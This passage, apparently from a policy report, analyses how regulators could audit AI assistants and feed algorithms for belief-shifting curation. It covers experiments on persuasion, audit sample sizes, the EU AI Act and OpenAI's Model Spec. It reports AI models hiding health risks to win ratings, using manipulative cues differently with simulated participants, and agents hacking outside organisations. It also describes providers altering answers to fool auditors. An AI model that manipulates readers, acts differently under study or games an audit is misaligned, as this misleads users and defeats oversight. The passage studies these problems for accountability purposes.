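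The baseline also limits what the study can establish, because the six cards favoured one side too, like the twenty-item assistant's selection. The results therefore show how much more often a one-sided conversation moved people than one-sided cards did, but not how far the model moved them from what they would have believed after seeing balanced evidence. In the health experiments the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this may partly explain why the model looked weak there.

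A regulator with a ten-point limit could not use these results directly, because they show how many people changed sides, not how far each person moved. Someone who went from 10 to 45 moved 35 points but would not be counted, while someone who went from 49 to 51 would be. The regulator would need the original ratings.

Responses also differed by country on every outcome in every domain. Participants in India differed from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, although their existing views on those subjects grew stronger less often. These comparisons combine people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so they show that populations respond differently to persuasion, but not that the model's advantage over the cards varied by country. Even so,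 a company could not safely use an audit of American readers as evidence about Indian ones.

### Why counting tactics is not enough

If manipulative tactics reliably predicted belief change, an auditor could count them in transcripts and would not need participants. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested whether they do, using 1,035 conversations between people in the United States or the United Kingdom and GPT-4o. Participants asked everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six experimental conditions, the model had a hidden goal that was either harmful or meant to help.

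The researchers then scored the transcripts with the prompts from four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight of the nine scores had correlations with the size of the change between −0.05 and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14.

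The test was demanding because it measured movement in either direction, so a person who moved 20 points away from the model's goal counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. But the result fits Google DeepMind's, and other research suggests a reason for both. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans judged statements before and after reading an AI's response. The largest changes followed responses that contained more facts, statistics and citations in a moderately confident tone. These features are not manipulative cues, so a detector of such cues should not flag them.

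Random assignment can also test a remedy. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, all 488 participants talked with the same manipulative agent, and 238 had an interface that exposed its tactics. Exposing the tactics cut the average shift by 78%. After allowing for differences between topics, the reduction was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

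One explanation for why the interface helped, even though tactics hardly predict belief change, is that it changed how people regarded the agent. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice told participants that it could be manipulative, and they could then look up its tactics and the hidden goals behind them. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The general warning may have caused much of the effect, but the experiment can't separate it from the tags on individual messages. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report that a chatbot they knew to be manipulative had persuaded them.

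The interface also had access to the agent's plan, which an outside auditor would lack. The agent chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that choice. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Studies of conversations test the effects of argument more than those of curation. The closest large-scale evidence on curation comes from social media, where other people write the posts and the platform chooses which ones each user sees and in what order. The comparison is imperfect because some posts are false.

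During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. One hypothesis was that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

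*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a random group of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, found no sign that content from like-minded sources was polarising people either.

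Researchers later disagreed about which version of the ranked feed the experiment had tested. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment. The original study had found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference.

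Their estimate is also uncertain, because the public does not know when most of the changes took effect, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The criticism is mainly about what people saw, not what they came to believe. But the finding on political attitudes depends on the same control group, whose feed Meta had made more cautious for part of the experiment, so the usual feed might have had a different effect.

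Later researchers worked without a platform's cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days and changed some participants' feeds for the last seven. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and in another it inserted extra ones.

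On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of the flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. The first experiment is the purer example of curation, because the extension didn't add or delete any posts, and anyone who scrolled far enough would still reach the flagged ones. However, the outcome measured was a feeling rather than a belief about the world.

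In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X used in 2023, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts by news organisations.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the parties did not detectably change.

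An auditor who asked only about people's feelings toward political parties would therefore have cleared X's algorithm. But Piccardi and colleagues changed these feelings by targeting the posts most likely to affect them. An audit's findings depend on which beliefs or feelings it measures, so a company that chose what to measure could pick ones that seldom change.

### Whether switching a feed off reverses its effect

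When Gauthier and colleagues began their study, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was X's default. Moving some of them to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. They ended up 0.02 standard deviations more conservative on the combined index than those who stayed, a difference well within chance. The group that started on the ranked feed was about three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so the result was precise enough to rule out a liberal shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

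The likely explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. X's chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after the user switched back. Gauthier and colleagues calculated what these participants' chronological feeds would have contained after the seven weeks and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

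The experiment assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their own starting feeds. Those who began on the chronological feed were older, had more education and used X more often. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish to control what one sees, could have influenced both the choice of starting feed and the response to a new one. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment. A direct test would switch it on for new users, then off for half of them, and compare the two groups.

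If the explanation is right, the Meta experiments are less reassuring than they seem. The researchers took the ranked feed away from people who had already used it, sometimes for years, and found that their politics stayed the same. That could happen if the feed had no influence, but also if it had already changed whom people followed and what they believed. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant changes beliefs should therefore give it to new users rather than take it away from existing ones.

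The same problem applies to remedies. Suppose the ministry's assistant has led readers to subscribe to a campaign's newsletter. Ordering the ministry to withdraw the assistant would stop it from influencing new readers, but those who had already subscribed would still get the newsletter every week.

### How many people an audit needs

People's beliefs vary widely, so small average shifts are hard to detect. Auditors usually want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

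n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's beliefs and δ is the shift to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a one-point shift takes about 9,800 people per group. Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of people needed.

Asking people for their beliefs beforehand reduces the number of people an audit needs, because the auditor can allow for where each person started. If earlier and later beliefs correlate at r, the audit needs 1 − r² times as many people as it would otherwise. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs 36% as many.

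| Average shift to detect | People per group | People per group if earlier beliefs correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 35 |
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |

The last column may be too optimistic for persuasive systems. When a system changes some people's beliefs a lot and others' not at all, earlier beliefs predict later ones less well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the median change was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. The correlation between earlier and later beliefs is likely to be high when a system has little effect, which is also when an auditor needs the most precision.

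By this formula, the 488 people in the disclosure experiment were more than enough to detect a difference of 12 points. Piccardi and colleagues had 727 people in their experiment on reducing hostile posts, which was close to the minimum needed to detect the effect they estimated, 2.1 degrees. The 95% confidence interval was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could have been negligible or almost twice as large as the estimate.

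An auditor needs about 100 people per group to distinguish a ten-point shift in beliefs from no shift, but enforcing a ten-point limit can require many more. If a company has tuned its assistant to shift beliefs by only nine points, the auditor has to tell nine from ten, and measuring that one-point difference takes about 9,800 people per group.

The outcome of an audit also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an audit with 98 people in each group measures a shift of five points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The assistant passes if the regulator has to prove that the shift exceeds ten points, but fails if the company has to prove that it is below ten. A company therefore benefits from small, imprecise studies under the first rule and has a reason to pay for large ones under the second.

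An average over all readers may also miss differences between them. Detecting that a system moves half of its readers one point further than the other half takes four times as many people as detecting a one-point average shift. Testing a hundred policies separately, with 3,500 people in each group, would take 700,000 sets of answers, though one person could answer questions about several policies. A regulator would probably use small studies to screen many topics and save large ones for elections or for systems with millions of users.

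### What short experiments can miss

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of a single conversation, and the longest feed experiments lasted a few months. People may use the same assistant for years, and its influence could build up over that time or fade as they learn to discount what it shows them. Emotions can fade quickly. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while reading their feeds, but not in a survey at the end. Longer studies also lose participants. In the X experiment, 4,965 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey completed the last one. Such losses make the results misleading if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

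To limit how much the groups influence each other, an auditor can assign whole towns to one version or the other. But people in the same town tend to have similar beliefs, so each additional person provides less information. If an auditor surveys 100 people in each town, and 2% of the variation in beliefs lies between towns, the auditor needs about three times as many people as when assigning individuals. Detecting a one-point shift would then take about 29,000 people per group if the auditor has no earlier ratings.

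#### Simulated participants

Language models might replace some of the human participants in these audits. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested four models by giving them a transcript and the person's starting belief and asking them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by about 14 points on average. Giving the models people's demographic details and personality scores did not reliably improve the predictions.

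The models did better on averages, which matter more for an audit. Depending on the model and the information it had, the average prediction was between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 points too high. That might be accurate enough to screen for ten-point shifts, but not to detect one-point shifts. These models could also read real people's replies. A fully simulated reader would have to produce the replies, and the system under audit may respond differently to simulated replies than to real ones. Google DeepMind's researchers found that their model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

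#### Research ethics

Experiments on manipulation usually involve deceiving people. Google DeepMind invented the charities that participants could give money to, and kept participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the charities up. Afterwards it explained the deception and quizzed them to check that they had understood. Researchers also avoid serious harm, so they study mild cases. *The Hidden Puppet Master* left out subjects such as self-harm and illegal activity, and may therefore underestimate the effects of manipulation when more is at stake.

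Even a careful explanation may not undo every effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell between the start and end of the study, with or without the protective interface. Participants in the X experiment agreed to use an assigned feed, and an ethics committee approved the study. But if switching the algorithm off doesn't reverse its influence, returning participants to their old feeds could not have restored their earlier views.

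Auditing a system already on the market raises fewer of these problems, because participants encounter only what ordinary users do, and some get a baseline that may be better. Testing before release may expose people to an influence they would otherwise have avoided, which is a reason to start with small groups and to stop early if the shift in beliefs is large.

### Providers that treat auditors differently

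An experiment measures the system its participants used, which may not be the one everyone else gets. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not screened all its advertising.

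Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider a company that must approve two groups of applicants at similar rates. If the auditor sends 400 test applications, half from each group, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the limit, the company can hide the excess by changing two answers.

Advance notice makes it easier for a company to cheat on an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that auditors currently have to warn platforms before an audit, and proves that a company can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. The auditor therefore needs some reference data that the company has never seen. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test questions too. The company has to answer a much larger set of questions,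 and encryption prevents it from learning which answers the auditor reads, so it would have to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing.

Both papers concern yes-or-no decisions, not beliefs, but their methods would suit an assistant that gives everyone the same selection of evidence. A regulator could require the ministry to submit its six items for each of 1,000 policies, and then test readers on twenty of those policies without announcing in advance which ones. To look balanced on those twenty, the ministry would have to submit balanced selections for nearly all 1,000. The regulator could also check the submissions against what ordinary users had received. If the ministry had altered 5% of the selections, comparing 60 at random would reveal at least one alteration about 95% of the time.

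This would not work for a chat assistant, because each conversation depends on what the reader types. The auditor could instead recruit people who use the assistant through their own accounts, as both experiments on X did, so that the company can't easily tell them from other users. The auditor would then have less control: Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

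A company could change its system for everyone while an audit was under way. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done so without their knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics registered the design of the Meta experiment in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A regulator could require companies to keep a dated log of such changes and to repeat the audit when a change is large enough to affect the result.

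## How existing laws and developers' rules word the test

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways, whether distorting their behaviour is the aim or only the result. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed covering only systems intended to change behaviour. Lawmakers later extended the ban to systems that have that effect and to a wider range of techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

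The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
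- The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It covers deployers as well as developers, which the Act calls providers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

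### How a technique can be purposeful when nobody intended it

The European Commission applies the word "purposefully" to the technique rather than to a person. A technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. This test requires no proof that anyone intended harm or that a human intended the manipulation.

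According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contains many examples of them, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its answers. The Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first explanation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings, which learned to leave out the dangers of smoking, is an example of the second.

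Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count, as long as the developer took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. An assistant that picks the six shortest items would probably be exempt, because the slant plays no part in its choice.

The condition about precautions is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". A developer who fails to test a system may be negligent, but negligence does not make an accidental slant purposeful. The Court of Justice could read the word more strictly and require proof that someone designed the technique to influence people, or that training selected the technique because it influenced them. That reading would still cover the model that hid the dangers of smoking, but not the assistant that picks short items, even if its developer was careless.

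The other two kinds of technique could more easily include curation. The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. The guidelines cite a 2013 EU consumer law case, *Trento Sviluppo*, for the principle that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

The Commission's definition of subliminal techniques covers influence that people are unaware of, whose workings they do not understand, or whose effects on their decisions and opinions they do not notice. The term therefore includes more than images that flash by too quickly to notice. This definition is very close to the broad one that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman recommended in 2023. One of the Commission's examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people do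 not notice other content. An assistant that gives a reader four strong arguments and leaves out the best objections does something similar, although the guidelines are aimed at systems that exploit weaknesses in attention.

### The objective or the effect

The third condition resembles the two drafts joined by "or". The European Commission says the objective may belong to the developer, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for objectives that nobody explicitly programmed. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the "intended purpose" that a developer states in its instructions or sales material, where a manipulative aim seldom appears. A deployer therefore could not escape the ban just by writing "increase enrolment" in its instructions. An authority trying to show that the system had its own objective would still need evidence,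 such as a change in what the system selects when the reader's opinion cannot change.

The guidelines call intent to distort behaviour a sufficient but not a necessary condition for the ban. Intent can satisfy only the distortion part of the test, because significant harm must still be likely. The ban therefore does not cover an assistant that tries to persuade readers of a harmless opinion.

The ban can cover a system that is likely to distort behaviour, or capable of doing so, even if it has not yet done so. This is judged by scientific knowledge and any information about the system's influence in real life. For example, a well-being chatbot might lead some users to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. The ban applies if users could be expected to follow such advice and the developer took no suitable precautions, even if the developer wanted only to keep people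 healthy.

This part of the test is easier to meet than the effect-based draft's requirement of a measured shift. An authority considers the "average" member of the targeted group, and does not have to prove that the system changed the decisions of any particular share of users. The idea comes from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts and authorities decide how such a person would typically react, with help from behavioural research.

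Many of Enke's participants ignored missing numbers even though they knew the selection rule. This weakens the argument a deployer could make that a careful reader knows six items leave information out. The Court of Justice also accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. When a system tailors its influence to each person, authorities can consider specific individuals instead of the average consumer.

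### A decision the person would not otherwise have taken

The ban applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission uses three different baselines for this comparison in different parts of the guidelines: what people would have done without interacting with the system, what they would have done without the manipulative technique, and what they might have done if they had been fully aware of the influence.

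These comparisons can produce different results. Suppose a reader will sign a petition for the policy if they are more than 65% confident that it would reduce accidents. After seeing four favourable items and two opposing ones, the reader is 69% confident and signs.

Without the assistant, the reader might have read nothing, stayed at 50% and not signed, or they might have read the campaign leaflet, reached 88% and signed anyway. If the assistant had picked six items at random, the reader would have seen at least four favourable ones, and signed, in about 54% of draws, so under that baseline they would probably have signed without the slant. If the reader had been fully aware of the selection, their decision would have depended on what they inferred about the fourteen missing items.

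The second comparison suits curation best because it separates the technique from the assistant's ordinary usefulness. But it requires someone to specify what the assistant would have shown without manipulating anyone. This is easy for flashing images, where the baseline is the same video without them. For a selection of six pieces of evidence, an authority has to choose whether the baseline is six random items, a balanced six or the six most relevant.

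### Why a change of belief is probably not enough

The last condition excludes most political curation. The European Commission lists mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so a one-point shift in the beliefs of ten million people would probably not qualify, even though it could decide an election.

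The Commission's guidelines count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a form of impaired decision-making. But if a reader becomes more favourable to the policy and does nothing about it, there is no distorted decision and no obvious significant harm. If the reader signs a petition, there is a decision but still no obvious significant harm.

The Commission's own review supports this reading. Some respondents to a 2025 public consultation proposed new bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists AI-generated personas used for political messaging among the practices that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, given current uses of AI and recorded incidents. An invented person who argues for a party is more obviously manipulative than a list of six true facts. The Future of Privacy Forum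 similarly observes that political targeting based on automated profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

A change in belief could still lead to a harm that counts under the Act. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission's examples there include a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence, and the change in belief is dangerous because of what people may do next.

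Curation could also lead to such a harm. Suppose an assistant answers questions about a medicine with six true items but omits a dangerous interaction with another common drug, and a reader takes both and becomes seriously ill. The harm and the changed decision are clear, so the case would depend on whether the omission was a manipulative or deceptive technique. It might qualify if the assistant had learned that alarming facts lowered its ratings. If the assistant had picked the shortest items, the developer could call the omission incidental, but the developer would have to point to the precautions it took.

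The Commission also exempts lawful persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and emotion, explains the system's objectives and gives people relevant and accurate information. The exemption covers the tutor who corrects a mistake, and even a language course that uses subliminal techniques, if its users know about them and freely agree. It would not cover a ministry's assistant that hid its support for the policy, but concealment alone would not breach Article 5(1)(a), which also requires significant harm.

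### Amendments and enforcement

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but nobody could enforce them under the Act until 2 August 2026. As a result, most of the member states at a 2025 consultation had little practical experience by which to judge the list of bans and so saw no need to change it, according to the European Commission.

A law amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none to the wording of Article 5(1)(a). Two of them add bans, one on sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent and the other on child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

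Who enforces the rules depends on the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions use.

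If the ministry in the twenty-item example built its assistant on another company's model, a national authority would therefore be responsible for enforcement. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the ministry might break the ban without facing a fine. Some authorities may also not be ready. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

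The AI Office can now request information and run evaluations, which would help it investigate both aims and effects. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. Their reports could reveal internal memos about a company's aims.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation did not concern manipulation, so it will not settle what "purposefully" means.

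Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are AIs. The Commission expects this to reduce deception, but it would do little about curation. The conspiracy dialogues worked whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI, and users could not learn about the fourteen missing items from a label.

### European rules that do not require significant harm

EU consumer law covers some of the curation that the AI Act leaves out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices that are likely to cause an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the AI Act that the directive does not require significant harm, and that an authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed.

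A company that sold insurance in the EU with a slanted but complete summary like those in JANUS might break consumer law even if every fact in the summary was correct. The case would depend on the likely effect on buyers, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the model chose the wording. But the directive covers commercial practices, so it would not apply to a summary that only changed a reader's mind about road safety.

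The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to identify and assess systemic risks that arise from the design or working of their services, including their algorithms. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting the algorithms. These duties apply whether or not anyone at the company intended to cause the risks.

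This is an effect-based duty without a fixed limit. A platform may have to find out whether its feed changes what users believe and respond if the risk is serious, but changing beliefs does not by itself breach the duty. Under such a duty, X itself might have to run an experiment like the one by Gauthier and colleagues and explain what it did about the result. The weakness is that the company is the first to judge both the size of the risk and the right response.

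Another provision of the Digital Services Act bans dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or coerce users into actions they may not intend. The ban is better suited to hiding a "cancel" button behind three menus than to choosing which evidence to show users. The Future of Privacy Forum says the provision applies only where the EU's data protection law does not.

A chat assistant that is not part of a platform or search engine may fall outside the Digital Services Act. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission includes harmful manipulation among those risks. The developers' duty applies before anyone knows which ministry or company will deploy the model.

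EU rules on political advertising restrict the means of persuasion, regardless of its aim or effect. An advertiser that targets people online may use only data collected from those people, with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics. It must also disclose the main parameters of the targeting and any use of AI. An inspector can check all this without surveying readers or examining a model. But if the ministry shows everyone the same six items, it targets nobody, so the limits on personal data do not restrict its selection.

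### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers' own rules can cover political answers that cause no significant harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited steering users in pursuit of an agenda and instructed models to be objective by default while remaining willing to explore other views. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the same version prohibited steering users through selective emphasis.

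The second rule comes close to naming curation, but its wording raises a problem that the first rule's does not. "With an agenda" describes a reason for acting, while selective emphasis is a property of the answer that anyone can look for in the text. But every answer that shows six of twenty items emphasises some and omits others. To decide which selections break the rule, someone has to consider whether there was an agenda or say what a fair selection would have contained.

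The rules for businesses that build on OpenAI's models depend more on openness. Maginative reports that these businesses could adjust a model's style, set content preferences and give it a specialised role, but could not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI could restrict or withdraw access for businesses that broke this rule. Under it, the ministry had more freedom to run an assistant that openly supported its policy than one that claimed to be impartial.

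In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to guide a model in hard cases.

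According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm partly means accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This includes effects that nobody wanted but someone could have predicted. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, which could extend to telling the reader that it left fourteen items out of its selection.

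Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Researchers could test this by asking whether readers can state the best argument on each side after using the assistant. They would not have to measure how far readers' beliefs moved. Someone who saw five favourable items and one objection might be 84% confident in a claim, the level the full record supports, and still fail this test.

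Values this broad can cover forms of steering that a list of banned techniques would miss, but outsiders would find it harder to show that a model had violated them. OpenAI writes the rules and trains its models to follow them, and its interests may influence what it counts as good judgement. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the October 2025 version, and that goal could favour cautious answers on controversial subjects regardless of what the evidence supports.

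### Ways to combine the two tests

A law could forbid steering when either the intent test or the effect test is met, or only when both are. If either is enough, the law forbids failed attempts and innocent side effects. If both are required, an authority must prove that the deployer intended to steer beliefs and measure a shift in those beliefs, so the deployer can avoid liability by defeating either part of the case.

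US discrimination law suggests a third option. A measured disparity, such as a hiring test that rejects far more applicants from one group than from another, can shift the burden to the employer to justify the practice. Applied to beliefs, the procedure might have three steps:

1. The regulator shows that an assistant moves readers further than a stated limit from a baseline fixed in advance.
2. The deployer has to show that its way of selecting material meets a genuine need of its readers.
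3. The regulator can reply that another way of selecting would meet the same need with a smaller shift.

Suppose the ministry's assistant shows the six newest items, five of which favour the policy. Readers end at 84%, compared with an average of 60% for a random six, a 24-point shift that exceeds a ten-point limit. The ministry replies that readers want recent evidence. The regulator then proposes showing the four newest favourable items and the two newest opposing ones, roughly the proportion in the full record. Readers would end at 69%, nine points above the random average, and the evidence would be almost as recent. The ministry would have to adopt this method or explain why it would serve readers worse.

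The table applies the three options to the four cases that separated the drafts.

| Case | Either test is enough | Both tests are necessary | Burden-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and shift | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, unless the deployer can justify the shift |
| Aim without shift | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Shift without aim | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, unless the deployer can justify the shift |
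| Neither | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Under burden-shifting, intent still matters as evidence about the deployer's justification. If a memo shows that the ministry tried ten sorting rules and kept "newest first" because it won the most support, the ministry's argument about recent evidence is much weaker. Without a memo, the regulator does not have to establish the model's intent. The deployer has the logs, the instructions and often the developer's help, so it can explain the selection better than the regulator can.

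The procedure also treats welcome changes in belief case by case. A tutor can justify changing a student's mind by citing the evidence and the student's request for help. A warning about two dangerous medicines needs hardly any defence. Lawmakers and regulators don't have to write an exemption for teaching in advance, although people who teach would have to be ready to give their reasons.

Burden-shifting would not catch a company that tuned its assistant to stop at nine points, just under a ten-point limit. A law could add a lower limit, such as three points, for cases where the regulator can prove intent. The regulator would then need a much larger study to detect the smaller effect.

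### Objections to burden-shifting

#### The power to set the baseline

Discrimination cases compare outcomes for two groups of real people, but a shift in belief has no such natural baseline. The same six items can look too sceptical against one baseline and too favourable against another, so whoever chooses the baseline largely decides who has to justify themselves.

This power is most dangerous when the government holds it. A government could choose a baseline that made its own ministry's assistant look neutral and a critic's assistant look biased. An independent body could set the baseline instead, publish it before any test and let both sides nominate items for the pool. But if supporters added twenty favourable items that repeated existing ones, 32 of the 40 items would favour the policy, and a random six would contain 4.8 favourable items on average instead of 3.6. Someone would have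 to remove the duplicates, and would gain some of the power the procedure was meant to limit.

#### Free expression

Newspapers, teachers and campaigners all choose which true things to present. A rule that made them justify themselves whenever they changed people's minds would most burden those whose arguments worked. A publisher would have to justify an accurate report that persuaded readers, but not propaganda too dull to persuade anyone.

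Defenders of the rule could reply that an assistant differs from a newspaper because it answers millions of people individually, and many of them assume it is neutral. This supports a narrow rule more than a general one. The rule could apply only to assistants that present themselves as neutral, and only to delicate states such as political beliefs. It would then allow an openly partisan assistant to be as selective as a campaign leaflet.

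Even a narrow rule might make assistants less useful, because a company that feared an investigation could train its model to hedge or to refuse political questions. Claude Opus 4.7 became less helpful when Phan and colleagues instructed it to be even-handed. An assistant that always refused would also be right at this rule's limit, because a reader who gets no answer stays at 50%, ten points below the average for a random six.

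#### Chance findings and convenient reasons

If a regulator tests 100 policies, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about five will appear to break the limit by chance even if none does. The deployer would have to defend each of these selections, though none had an unusual effect. Repeating the test with new readers before requiring a defense would remove most of these cases, but it would require more participants.

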